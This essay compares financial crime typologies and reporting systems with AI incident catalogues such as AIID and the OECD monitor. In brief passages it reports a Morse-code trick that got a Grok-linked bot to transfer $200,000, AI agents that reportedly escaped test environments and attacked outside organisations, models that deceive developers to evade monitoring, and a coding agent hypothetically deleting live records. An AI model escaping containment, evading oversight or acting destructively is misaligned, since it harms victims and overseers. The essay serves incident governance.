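# Keeping catalogues of AI failures and misuse current: lessons from financial crime typologies

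## What typologies and AI incident catalogues are

A financial crime typology describes a recurring method of financial crime. Agencies draw typologies from past cases and usually publish them with warning signs, so that banks can recognise methods they have not seen before. Catalogues of AI incidents and misuse are a newer attempt at something similar. In either field, a catalogue is a maintained collection of recorded cases or methods and the categories used to sort them.

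### One method, from case to detection rule

Banks in the United States must send the government a report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Someone with a large amount of criminal cash can try to avoid the report by splitting the money into smaller deposits. US law calls this structuring, and many people in the field call it smurfing. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives the legal definition. Cash transactions count as structuring if the person making them is trying to evade the report, regardless of the amount, the number of banks or the number of days.

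Between October 2018 and February 2019, a former federal firearms agent from Omaha deposited $99,900 at two banks, according to KJAN's *Former Omaha ATF Agent Pleads Guilty to Structuring Money Transactions*. Keeping each deposit to $10,000 or less would take at least ten deposits. A judge later imposed a year of probation and a $5,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa's *Former Omaha ATF Agent Sentenced for Structuring Money Transactions* (2022). This is a case because it concerns one person and particular dates and sums.

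A South Dakota man instead took money out, through cash withdrawals and cheques of less than $10,000 on the same day or within a few days, according to *Harrisburg Man Sentenced for Illegal Structuring of Financial Transactions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Dakota, 2025). The two cases share few details but use the same method, and a typology describes what they have in common. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), a regional body with 41 members, uses the term "typology" when a series of arrangements uses the same methods (APG, 2025). Its one-sentence entry for structuring describes many small transactions, often by several people and sometimes through several accounts, that stay below a reporting threshold.

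A bank clerk sees transactions and customers but not the method behind them. An indicator, or red flag, is an observable sign that a known method may be in use. FFIEC's *Appendix F* lists dozens, including cash deposits just under a reporting threshold and groups of people who enter a branch together to make deposits. An indicator is a reason to look more closely, not proof of crime. A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday may have an innocent explanation, and FFIEC tells banks not to assume that the deposits are criminal.

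A detection rule is an indicator turned into a test that a computer can run on data. Suppose a bank's software raises an alert whenever a customer makes three or more cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days. The Monday and Wednesday customer would not trigger an alert, but a restaurant that deposits $9,000 of takings every night would trigger a false one. The rule could easily have missed the Omaha deposits, because ten deposits spaced evenly over those four months would have been about thirteen days apart, and each bank would have seen only some of them.

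Two measures of how well such a rule works are precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that trigger an alert. If 50 of the bank's customers are splitting deposits and the rule flags 100 customers, including 20 of those 50, its precision is 20% and its recall is 40%. The bank can estimate precision by investigating its alerts. Recall is much harder to estimate because the bank does not know about the 30 customers the rule missed.

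Coverage, a cruder measure, is the share of catalogued patterns for which a defender has at least one detection rule. It counts a bad rule as much as a good one. APG lists 23 laundering methods and instruments in its introduction to the subject, so a bank with a rule only for structuring would cover about 4% of them.

A typology and the rules that banks derive from it also go out of date at different speeds. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1970, and *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) described pressure in Congress to raise it. By September the Treasury was considering higher thresholds, according to *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026). If the threshold rose to $20,000, APG's sentence about structuring would still be true, but the rule in the example above would flag the wrong deposits.

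### Who reports and who publishes

The report on large cash transactions is automatic, but a suspicious activity report, which some countries call a suspicious transaction report, depends on judgement. A bank or other firm must send one to the authorities when it suspects crime. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, confirmed in joint guidance with the banking regulators that a US bank must file one for deposits near the cash threshold only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the cash report. Canada's agency, FINTRAC, requires more than a hunch but less than proof. In FINTRAC's *Indicators* (2016), an alert about the proceeds of human trafficking, the test is whether another person with similar training would probably reach the same suspicion from the same material. FINTRAC also wants banks to read indicators together, since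 a single transaction can look normal in isolation.

These reports go to a financial intelligence unit, the national agency that receives and analyses them and passes intelligence to investigators. FinCEN and FINTRAC are two such units. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. Its rule on reporting, which appears in CFATF's *Recommendation 20*, tells countries to require firms by law to report their suspicions promptly. Its rule on the units, in CFATF's *Recommendation 29*, says they should also be able to ask reporting firms for more information and have timely access to police and administrative records. A unit with these powers can connect deposits that two banks have reported separately.

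FATF has also studied laundering methods since it began, according to its *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Typologies 2004-2005*. Regional bodies and national agencies publish their own typologies and indicators. Banks build detection rules from these publications, the rules produce alerts, and some alerts lead to new reports. So, at least in principle, the people who write the typologies hear from the people who use them.

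### AI failure and AI misuse

An AI failure is harm or near harm that an AI system's own behaviour causes without anyone intending it. One example would be a coding agent that deletes a company's live customer records while carrying out a harmless instruction.

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system, or a deliberate attack on one, to cause harm or gain an unlawful advantage. In Southeast Asia's scam compounds, for example, criminal groups hold trafficked workers and force them to defraud people online. APG reports that AI and real-time translation tools are reducing these groups' need for recruits who speak several languages. Stealing a company's trained model would also be misuse, because the AI system is the target.

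Intent distinguishes AI misuse from AI failure, much as it distinguishes structuring from a series of ordinary deposits, and it can be just as hard to establish from a log. If an assistant reveals confidential data, the log may not immediately show whether a user tricked it or it made a mistake.

### Events, methods and risks

People use the word "catalogue" for collections that hold quite different things.

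A catalogue of events records things that happened, and each entry corresponds to a case like the one in Omaha. Some definitions in use include events that could have caused harm, while others require actual harm, according to the comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). There is also no agreement on how to count incidents. Ten or more deposits in Omaha make one case because a single purpose connects them, but it is unsettled whether the same mistake made by one model in a thousand separate deployments is one incident or a thousand.

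A catalogue of methods, such as APG's list of laundering methods, has one entry for each way of doing something, however often it has been done. Catalogues of attacks on computer systems, including AI systems, commonly describe a method at several levels of detail. Deposit splitting can be described in roughly the same way.

| Level | Meaning | In deposit splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The adversary's immediate aim | Keep the cash out of the bank's reports |
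| Technique | The way of achieving it | Split the sum into smaller transactions |
| Sub-technique | A more specific way | Spread the deposits over several banks |
| Procedure | One concrete instance | The $99,900 paid into two banks in Omaha |

A financial typology is normally based on actual cases, so readers can assume that criminals have used the method. But researchers who test AI systems by attacking them often find a technique before criminals do. An entry in an AI catalogue may therefore need a maturity level showing whether the technique has been shown only in research, demonstrated on a realistic system, or used in a real attack.

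A list of possible risks describes things that might happen, including some that never have. It can help people decide where to look, but it isn't evidence that any of those things has happened. In practice, the distinction between risk lists and incident records is blurred, because some keepers of incident records borrow their categories from risk lists. Sidhu and colleagues count the resulting mismatch among the field's open problems.

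What a catalogue is useful for depends on its taxonomy, the set of categories and the rules for applying them. Sidhu and colleagues divide the AI taxonomies they reviewed into those that classify incidents by cause and those that classify them by harm. A harm category such as "financial loss" is useful to someone counting victims but nearly useless to someone writing a detection rule, who needs to know how the loss came about. One catalogue can use both kinds of taxonomy, and a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy or version to those of another, lets readers move between them where the categories correspond.

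### How far the comparison holds

AI misuse closely resembles financial crime. FINTRAC warns that launderers try to make their transactions look like normal business, and someone using a chatbot to write fraudulent messages has the same reason to make each request look ordinary. Both kinds of offender also adjust to what defenders do. APG has repeatedly seen crime move to other countries when one country gets better at stopping it. When an AI company closes someone's account, that person can likewise try a competitor.

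In both fields, the evidence is also scattered among private firms. Neither bank in Omaha held the whole record. With AI, signs of an incident may be spread across the developer of a model, the cloud provider that runs it and the companies that build products on it, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that none of them can see every potential indicator of harm. Even within a single firm, software does not catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure covers operational faults and is weak evidence about misuse, which the person responsible has good reason not to report.

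Failures fit the comparison much less well. The coding agent that deletes the records is not trying to evade detection, and it will not change its behaviour in response to a published description of it. Aviation and industrial safety may be better models for such events. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this in AI. However, some failures do involve evasion. California's law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, classes as critical safety incidents certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. These cases need not involve a human adversary, but a detection method that assumes an honest system would be the wrong one for them.

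AI methods also change faster. Structuring has persisted through half a century of new banking technology, whereas a technique that works against one AI model may fail against its successor. Categories can go out of date too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy built around technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now leave most incidents under "other". But if categories are constantly revised, figures from different years stop being comparable. Finance has this problem in a milder form. APG's list now has an entry for virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, alongside old methods such as cash smuggling.

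The largest gap is that, in the arrangements Sidhu and colleagues surveyed in mid-2026, no body does for AI what a financial intelligence unit does for finance. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring AI companies to report certain serious incidents to public authorities. But those duties mostly apply after harm has occurred, whereas banks must report suspicions, and the survey found no standard requirements for what AI companies should monitor or report. Public incident databases rely largely on news stories and voluntary submissions. If a pattern shows up as one odd account at each of five companies, all five could miss it, and it might not appear in the databases either.

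A central agency would not be enough by itself, because investigators may never open most of the reports it collects. Banks, casinos and other firms in the United States filed about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). The same letter cited a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of cash reports.

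Anyone who wants to run an AI catalogue on the financial model has to decide how to turn a report of a single event into an entry that other people can use, and where to put a method that fits no existing category. They also have to decide how to revise entries while keeping one year comparable with another, and who should be allowed to read them, given that adversaries will read whatever is public. Finally, they face a question that financial agencies have faced for much longer, which is whether publishing these descriptions helps anyone catch more of what they describe.

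## How financial crime cases become published typologies

Case study 9 of the 114 in APG's yearly report for 2025 shows how a single event in Bangladesh became an entry that other people can use. The case began when a mobile payments company sent the authorities a suspicious activity report about an online gambling app, called Z Casino in the case study. Analysts found 51 mobile money accounts, registered to 50 businesses, that collected money for the app. The businesses looked like ordinary restaurants, online shops, construction suppliers and telemedicine providers. Within a year the accounts took in about $9.2 million, mostly in repeated payments of 100 to 600 taka (roughly $0.80 to $5).

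Money from these accounts moved to ten bank accounts, and from there to people and firms with no obvious link to the businesses, including cattle farms, travel agencies and housewives. The analysts suspected that it then left the country through hawala, an informal system in which dealers in different places pay out on each other's behalf and settle up later. The case study ends with the analysts sending law enforcement an intelligence report on 50 people and entities. It mentions no conviction, so a case can be published while it is still only a suspicion.

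### How APG compiles a yearly report

Most of APG's yearly report has no theme. Its secretariat compiles case studies, research, and notes on trends and enforcement from members and observer organisations. APG also runs projects on chosen subjects, and in early 2025 it formed a team to study scam compounds and human trafficking. At the Eurasian Group, a sister body, members can decide a project's subject at a full meeting. In November 2022 all the group's member states backed a Russian-led project on the criminal use of virtual assets.

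For the 2025 report, 17 of APG's 41 members and one observer jurisdiction sent cases, and 15 of those 17 members are in Asia. APG counts fraud in 59% of the cases and cash in 32%. These percentages cover only the cases that 18 governments chose to send, so they could change next year just because different governments contribute.

Indonesia and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime jointly led the scam compound project, whose 24 members came from ten APG member jurisdictions, an observer jurisdiction and an observer organisation. To gather evidence, the team reviewed existing research, interviewed companies that trace cryptocurrency and collected more than 160 questionnaires from public bodies and private firms. It then discussed the subject at APG's annual meeting and typologies workshop. The early findings are mostly percentages, which look more exact than they are. For example, 76% of members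 reported that scam compounds launder money through mule accounts (bank accounts that other people open or lend for the purpose). APG says elsewhere that two jurisdictions were 12% of respondents, which implies that about 17 governments answered and that 76% means 13 of them.

Before publication, APG removes the names of suspects, companies and foreign jurisdictions. It still names Bangladesh as the source of case 9, but would have called a second country "Jurisdiction X". Labels such as "Person A" refer to the same individual only within a single case study. Removing names protects people, but readers can't see when the same launderer or country appears in several cases. APG also withholds many cases entirely because they are sensitive or still before investigators or courts.

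The report lists most of its cases alphabetically by the country that sent them, so cases that share a method can be many pages apart. To group them, APG puts a line of standard terms under each title and ends the report with an index of those terms. One case can belong to several groups, as Case 9 does under fraud, gambling, smuggling and informal remittance, among other headings. The index also keeps headings with no cases, such as casinos in 2025, so readers can tell that a category was checked and had no cases that year.

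The index also has weaknesses. Its fraud heading covers 67 of the 114 cases, from romance scams to forgery, so it is very little help to someone writing a detection rule. The headings for virtual assets and for the firms that exchange them list the same 13 cases, so the second heading adds nothing in this report.

The next step is to derive indicators, or warning signs. Case 9 doesn't list any, but an analyst could draw at least two from it: several unrelated businesses repeatedly receive the same small round sums, and their takings then go to people outside their line of trade. A legitimate business, such as a chain of tea stalls, might also show the first pattern. For scam compounds, members did suggest indicators, but APG held them back for a fuller report due in 2026, so banks that read the 2025 report learned the method but not the indicators.

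In its methodology, APG explains how it edits cases but doesn't describe any procedure for checking them. At least one case contains an error. Case 6, about trafficking and online scams, converts transactions worth 141 billion Indonesian rupiah to about $5 million. At the exchange rates used elsewhere in the same case, the sum would be $8.5 million to $9.1 million. APG warns that its conversions are only indicative, and the mistake doesn't affect the description of the criminals' method, but it would matter to anyone adding up losses across the catalogue.

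A body can adopt a document, meaning its members formally approve it, without publishing it. When APG's report came out, for example, the Middle East and North Africa body had adopted a common method for assessing laundering risk but had not published it.

### From yearly surveys to single themes

FATF used to survey money laundering methods in general each year. In early 2004 its members set up a Working Group on Typologies to give the work more focus, and the group assigned defined subjects to separate project teams. FATF says this arrangement led to deeper research than before. The 2004–2005 report has one chapter from each of four teams, covering informal money transfer, the insurance industry, the proceeds of human trafficking and illegal migration, and general trends and indicators. FATF has since published a series of reports on single issues.

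FATF still publishes reports on criminal methods, including two recent ones that APG summarises. One sorts schemes for evading sanctions on weapons programmes into four typologies, which involve intermediaries, hidden ownership, virtual assets and shipping. The other covers the online sexual exploitation of children and includes indicators based on the amount, timing, frequency and description of payments. FATF also published guidance on national risk assessments, which helps governments judge where laundering is likely but doesn't describe how particular criminals do it. According to a headline on AMLP Forum's *FinCEN issues Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2023*, FATF reported in 2026 on decentralised finance (financial services that run on blockchains with little or no central management).

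A team working on one theme can question specialists and go into detail. But the themes overlap, and different bodies return to the same ones. In *Motivating a standardised approach to financial intelligence* (2024), Akartuna, Johnson and Thornton reviewed 105 typology reports published from 2002 onwards. FATF wrote 38, regional bodies 58, and Australia's financial intelligence unit the other nine. Five of the reports, from four bodies, are about human trafficking or smuggling. Others start from a type of business (such as casinos), an asset (such as gold) or a process (such as trade). A trafficker who bought gold with casino winnings would fit several of these reports, but perhaps none would describe the whole scheme.

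### What 105 reports contain

For each report, the three researchers recorded the people and organisations involved, the "value instruments" (the forms in which wealth moves, such as cash or gold) and the risk indicators. They described laundering at three levels (broad typologies, methods and specific techniques) and used the same levels for "concealment enhancers", a separate group of ways to hide things. Altogether they found 16 typologies, more than 200 kinds of actor, more than 200 value instruments and 2,565 indicators.

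The number of indicators varied widely between reports. The reviewers took 155 from FATF's 2010 report on money transfer and currency exchange businesses and none from its 2011 report on maritime piracy. They found 97 in APG's 2002 report and none in the next one. Some of the zeros may reflect how they counted, because they also recorded none for a 2021 FATF publication with "Risk Indicators" in its title. Even so, a bank that wanted every known indicator of a method would have to search dozens of documents that use different headings.

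Akartuna and colleagues argue for standardised reporting that cuts across typologies. Their coding scheme suggests what a standard entry could contain. The Z Casino case might look like this:

| Field | Z Casino |
|---|---|
| Actors | A gambling app, 50 apparent businesses, suspected hawala dealers |
| Value instruments | Mobile money and bank deposits |
| Typology | Passing criminal income off as business takings |
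| Method | Collecting the money through merchant accounts |
| Technique | Spreading small payments over dozens of accounts |
| Indicators | Unrelated businesses receive identical small sums; the money leaves for unrelated recipients |

With entries in this form, a bank could search for every method that uses merchant accounts, whether the crime behind it was gambling, fraud or trafficking. Two people filling in the table might still disagree about whether something is a method or a technique.

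*Crime scripting the criminal activities of money laundering* (2023) goes further and argues that laundering cannot properly be divided into separate typologies. The paper uses crime scripts, which break a crime into the steps an offender takes, to compare three laundering methods and find the points and pathways that characterise them.

Akartuna and colleagues tried something similar on a much larger scale. They took 793 laundering actions from their earlier review and linked them into a network of possible sequences. They then looked for the most central actions and for groups of actions that belong together. Each group is a candidate typology, derived from the structure of the data instead of a committee's choice of theme. This is a more systematic way to draw the categories, but because the actions come from published reports, the network can't include a method that no report described.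 It also doesn't show how often criminals use each scheme.

### Common categories for fraud

Agencies that count fraud have had to agree on categories for the more practical purpose of combining their figures. The OECD's *Classifying financial scams and frauds targeting consumers* reports on a 2025 questionnaire to public authorities in many countries. Forty-seven respondents had some classification system, five were developing one, and about half had none in use.

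Countries divide fraud into very different numbers of types. South Africa's financial conduct regulator, working with banks and other industries, identified 73 typologies. Colombia's regulator uses 20 types, and Japan's police use ten categories but count investment and romance scams on social media separately. One of Japan's categories could contain several of South Africa's, so a longer list doesn't mean more fraud or better knowledge of it.

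Many authorities in the European Union use a taxonomy from the Euro Banking Association, an industry body. It records facts about a payment, such as whether it crossed a border, whether the card was physically present and whether the customer passed a strong identity check. Banks already hold most of this information, which makes the taxonomy easy to apply consistently. But it covers only payment fraud, which leaves out investment scams. France's market regulator tags reports with keywords such as "wine investments" and adds a new keyword when a new scam appears. This makes the list of keywords quick to update, but the number of reports with a new keyword can't be compared with earlier years unless someone tags the old reports.

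OECD proposes describing each incident along ten dimensions instead of putting it in one box. They are:

- the target
- how the fraudster made contact
- the scheme
- the financial product involved
- the method of payment
- who detected the fraud
- whether the victim recovered the money
- whether the victim authorised the payment
- whether the firm had a licence
- what is known about the perpetrator

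Authorities would then treat the combinations that recur as the common types of fraud. This addresses a complaint from respondents that categories overlap and victims don't know which to choose. But it requires a lot of information, and the perpetrator is often unknown.

### A legal duty to publish

In the United States, section 6206 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires FinCEN to periodically publish information on threat patterns and trends, based on the reports that financial institutions file (FinCEN, *Financial Trend Analyses*). PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5318*, a summary of the statute, describes twice-yearly guidance on emerging threats. The Act also calls for typologies with data that banks can adapt for algorithms, but only where appropriate.

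FinCEN has used this duty to publish analyses of subjects including ransomware, stolen cheques and Chinese money laundering networks. APG's report draws on cases that governments select, whereas FinCEN can analyse the filings themselves, including suspicions that never led to a prosecution. These analyses can take months or years to appear. FinCEN published its ransomware figures for the first half of 2021 that October, but its analysis of virtual currency in child exploitation and trafficking, which covers 2020 and 2021, came out in February 2024.

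Besides the analyses, which describe what banks have already reported, FinCEN issues public and non-public advisories that suggest what banks should look for next. The advisories often contain typologies and red flags. According to FinCEN's *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets*, banks may use them to improve their monitoring systems.

### Learning only from criminals who were caught

All of these methods depend on someone noticing the crime. For Z Casino to become case 9, the payments company had to become suspicious, the analysts had to follow the money, and Bangladesh had to decide it could share the result. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the scheme never reaches the catalogue, and the schemes left out probably differ from the ones included.

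The distortion can be large. Suppose launderers run 900 simple schemes and 100 complex ones, and investigators catch one in five of the simple schemes but one in fifty of the complex. The record would contain 180 simple cases and two complex ones. Complex schemes would make up about 1% of the record although they were 10% of the schemes, and an analyst could not detect this error from the record alone.

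Real evidence on laundering raises this suspicion. Riccardi and Reuter (2024), in *The Varieties of Money Laundering and the Determinants of Offender Choices*, point out that journalists and politicians describe sophisticated schemes by corrupt officials and white-collar criminals, while research based mainly on criminal cases finds that drug dealers and similar offenders use simple, routine methods. Perhaps the police can't detect the sophisticated schemes, or perhaps the two accounts describe different people who launder differently. Riccardi and Reuter suggest several reasons why methods might differ, such as the kind of crime, the offender's education and the strictness of local controls, but they don't claim that their individual cases can test the theory.

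Italian data give some support for real differences. *Cleaning mafia cash* (Nazzari and Riccardi, 2024) studied about 2,800 offenders and found mostly unsophisticated laundering, often through property and vehicles, in or near Italy. These offenders were again known to the authorities, so the result can't rule out a hidden group with cleverer methods. *The behavioral heterogeneity of money laundering* (Nazzari, 2023) compared types of offender within 348 Italian investigations from 2016 to 2022. Its statistical method maps offenders and laundering methods close together when they tend to occur in the same cases.

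Italian mafias mostly put their money into legitimate businesses, while foreign organised crime groups preferred schemes outside the financial system and often sent money to their home countries. Other organised groups and unaffiliated offenders used more varied and sophisticated methods. Since Italian investigators caught some sophisticated laundering, poor detection alone is less likely to explain why the other cases were simple. But investigators may look for mafia money in different places from other money. At least some of the coding also relied on press releases, and agencies choose which successes to announce.

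There may be no average launderer on whom to base indicators. An indicator drawn from mafia investments in restaurants would do little to find a foreign group that avoids banks. Nazzari also warns that official risk assessments, which guide spending on enforcement, often rest on poor data or on expert opinion alone. Experts presumably base their opinions on the cases they have seen, so consulting more experts may repeat the bias.

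A catalogue could even make the bias worse, because a method without published indicators is less likely to cause an alert and become next year's case. Evidence from other sources can help reduce this bias. In APG's scam compound project, 71% of members named cryptocurrency and its exchanges as an important laundering channel, compared with 25% of private firms. The firms may see a narrower range of the crime, but the gap shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. In fraud cases, victims are another source of evidence because they often notice losses that no bank's software detected. Laundering cases mostly lack this source.

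### What an AI catalogue could copy

Much of APG's work requires no legal power. The keeper of an AI catalogue could choose a theme, form a team from several companies and research groups, and send everyone the same questionnaire. The keeper could also label each case with standard terms, include an index, keep headings that have no cases, and say how many organisations contributed. Even APG seems to depend on goodwill for its cases, since most of its members sent none. A catalogue keeper could improve on APG by publishing indicators with the method and having a second person check each entry.

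Removing identifying detail would be harder for AI cases than for financial crime. A laundering method usually still makes sense without the bank's name, but if an entry about an attack on an AI system leaves out the model, a defender may not know whether it applies to them. Naming the model, though, may make the company that reported the case easy to recognise and less willing to report again. The catalogue's keeper could hold the full record privately and publish only the type of model, though this would make the entry somewhat less useful.

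A voluntary catalogue can't copy the way the Z Casino case was put together. The payments company had a duty to report its suspicion, and analysts could trace the money across dozens of accounts and into banks. An AI company can describe what happened on its own service, but a catalogue keeper can't make a second company say whether the same person went there next. Trend analyses like FinCEN's are even harder to copy because they need a steady flow of compulsory reports. A group of AI companies could agree by contract to share some of this information, but there would still be no information from companies that didn't join, and misusers might prefer those companies.

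Companies can also destroy evidence without meaning to. Peru's financial regulator told the OECD that firms often take down a fraudulent website as soon as they find it, which protects customers but leaves less time and material for studying the scheme. An AI company that closes an abusive account can lose evidence in the same way unless it saves the relevant records first. It should also record how it found the account, whether through its own software, a complaint or a journalist. This is one of the OECD's ten dimensions and takes almost no effort to record at the time. If most entries came from one detection method, readers would have reason to suspect that the catalogue lacked the cases that method misses.

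## How AI catalogues collect and sort cases

In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly used a Morse code message to get a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, to transfer $200,000 in crypto tokens. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the event as Incident 1556 of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Banks must report suspected crime, but nobody is required to report incidents to AIID, so it depends on journalists, researchers and other volunteers, and on its own editors.

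### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and a public leaderboard encourages people to send more. These reports are usually news articles rather than confidential filings like a bank's suspicious activity reports. Editors accept or reject them under a set of rules that, according to the database, keeps growing because there is no agreed definition of artificial intelligence.

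To qualify as an incident in the AI Incident Database, an event must involve an AI system and an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The database uses a separate term, "issue", for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or become known. Under its instructions for editors, the database records public allegations and does not rule on every claim, so many of its titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

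Several reports can describe the same incident, so counting reports as incidents exaggerates the total. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents for March 2026, or about four reports per incident. By the end of July, the incident numbers had reached 1618, with 148 added since the start of May.

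Nearly every entry has a title, a description, an approximate date and the names of the AI system, the organisation that allegedly deployed it and the people it harmed or nearly harmed. These fields help someone find all the incidents involving one company. They are less useful to someone writing a detection rule, because no field is specifically for the method. The method may be in the description or in optional labels, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries lack these labels.

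The editors' own research also affects what the database contains. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, then worked backwards through the local press to find earlier cases. These entries are a valuable record of events that the international media mostly ignored, but they can't be used to estimate Kosovo's share of the world's AI incidents that summer. Some new entries are also about old events, such as the failure of Google's Android system to send earthquake warnings in February 2023. A chart of new entries by month would therefore show when editors worked on cases rather than when the harm occurred.

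### Collections built from the news

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects cases from news articles and is still developing a way for the public to submit them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model filters out AI events that seem to involve no harm or danger, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

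The models then sort the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets their most common label. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the industry and the type of harm.

The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Of the first 17 entries on the list on 5 December, 11 were hazards, including a speech by the head of MI6 and an Anthropic investor's warning about human extinction. Such reports may interest policymakers, but they contain no case from which anyone could derive a method.

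The total also includes duplicates. The monitor has two entries for the same fall in Bitcoin's price, both dated 4 December. In October the OECD listed the discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, once as a hazard and once as an incident. A model compares new entries with old ones to merge such pairs, but it evidently misses some.

The models also have trouble telling actual harm from possible harm. They classed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident even though bank staff had stopped the target, an 81-year-old man, from losing any money. AIID could accept the case as a near harm, but under the OECD's own definition it looks more like a hazard.

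Between late October and 5 December, the OECD's total grew by about 1,080 entries, or roughly 25 a day. AIID added fewer than two a day from May to July. Some of the OECD's growth may come from older events, which it is still reprocessing, but most of the gap is probably because the OECD uses software to scan world news, while AIID relies on a few editors who choose what to research.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also collects cases from the media and accepts public submissions. It holds more than 2,200 incidents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). Its definition covers public events that cause or could cause harm. For each incident, AIAAIC records the sector, the technology, its purpose and its effects on individuals, society, the environment and the company that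 provided the technology. Adding its total to the others would count many events several times, since all these collections draw on news coverage.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label AIID's reports and collects no cases of its own. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts its current size at 1,600 incidents. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the labelling process. The model summarises each incident and assigns it to categories of risk. In a separate step, it rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. For this step the model is given only structured facts about the harm, because commentary in the news stories had led it to misclassify cases. It also writes a short reason for each label, so that people can trace mistakes.

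All four collections have trouble with events that nobody publicises. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found a lack of incident reporting by AI developers, governments and organisations that adopt AI. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 AIID incidents and found few about bias or models that gradually become less accurate. Huwyler suspects that companies keep such failures to themselves.

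A comparison with expert opinion also suggests that publicity affects which incidents are recorded. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a ranked list of the main risks to applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking with one derived from incident records. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident data. In this type of attack, an attacker feeds a model text that it treats as an instruction. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts and second in the incident data. Publicity could explain the difference, because false stories are public by nature and a hidden instruction may leave nothing for a journalist to see. The experts may also overrate the attacks they find most interesting.

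### What developers publish and leave out

In Incident 1580, accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy. Outsiders might notice the posts, but only OpenAI can check its records to see which accounts used ChatGPT to write them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about this kind of misuse. A typical case describes what a group was trying to do, how it used the company's model and what the company did in response.

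In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic's report described the method and the kinds of organisation affected but did not name the victims. Like APG's case studies, such reports contain only the cases that their publisher selects, so readers can't use them to judge how common a method is. Companies also have good reason to withhold the exact prompts that worked and the signals that revealed an account's misuse.

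A developer's records won't show what someone does with a model downloaded to a private computer, or what happens to a phishing email after a chatbot has written it. Public databases can fill some of these gaps. AIID has an entry for Google's allegation that a group called Outsider Enterprise used the company's Gemini model to create phishing sites for text-message scams, and AIID's editors could add later reports from victims or courts to that entry.

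Threat reports can also be wrong. Incident 1587 concerns a report that the security company Koi Security produced with the help of AI. The report allegedly led to a business's web domains being blocked. A catalogue that copied such a report without checking it would repeat the mistake.

Developers disclose some failures as well as misuse. An entry in the OECD's monitor dated 4 December 2026 covers the European Commission's plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had reported that their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks, including some on outside organisations. Without these reports, a victim might have mistaken such an attack for an ordinary one.

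Independent researchers can tell a company about a weakness before anyone exploits it, but many companies make this difficult. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established channel for such reports. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and 17% for false statements by a model. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 AIID incidents and found that vendors concentrate on technical flaws, while most public incidents concern harmful content.

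### What companies must report by law

Sidhu and colleagues set out the definitions and most of the deadlines in the reporting laws of California, New York and the European Union. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives New York's deadline and start date, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new European dates.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Start |
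|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

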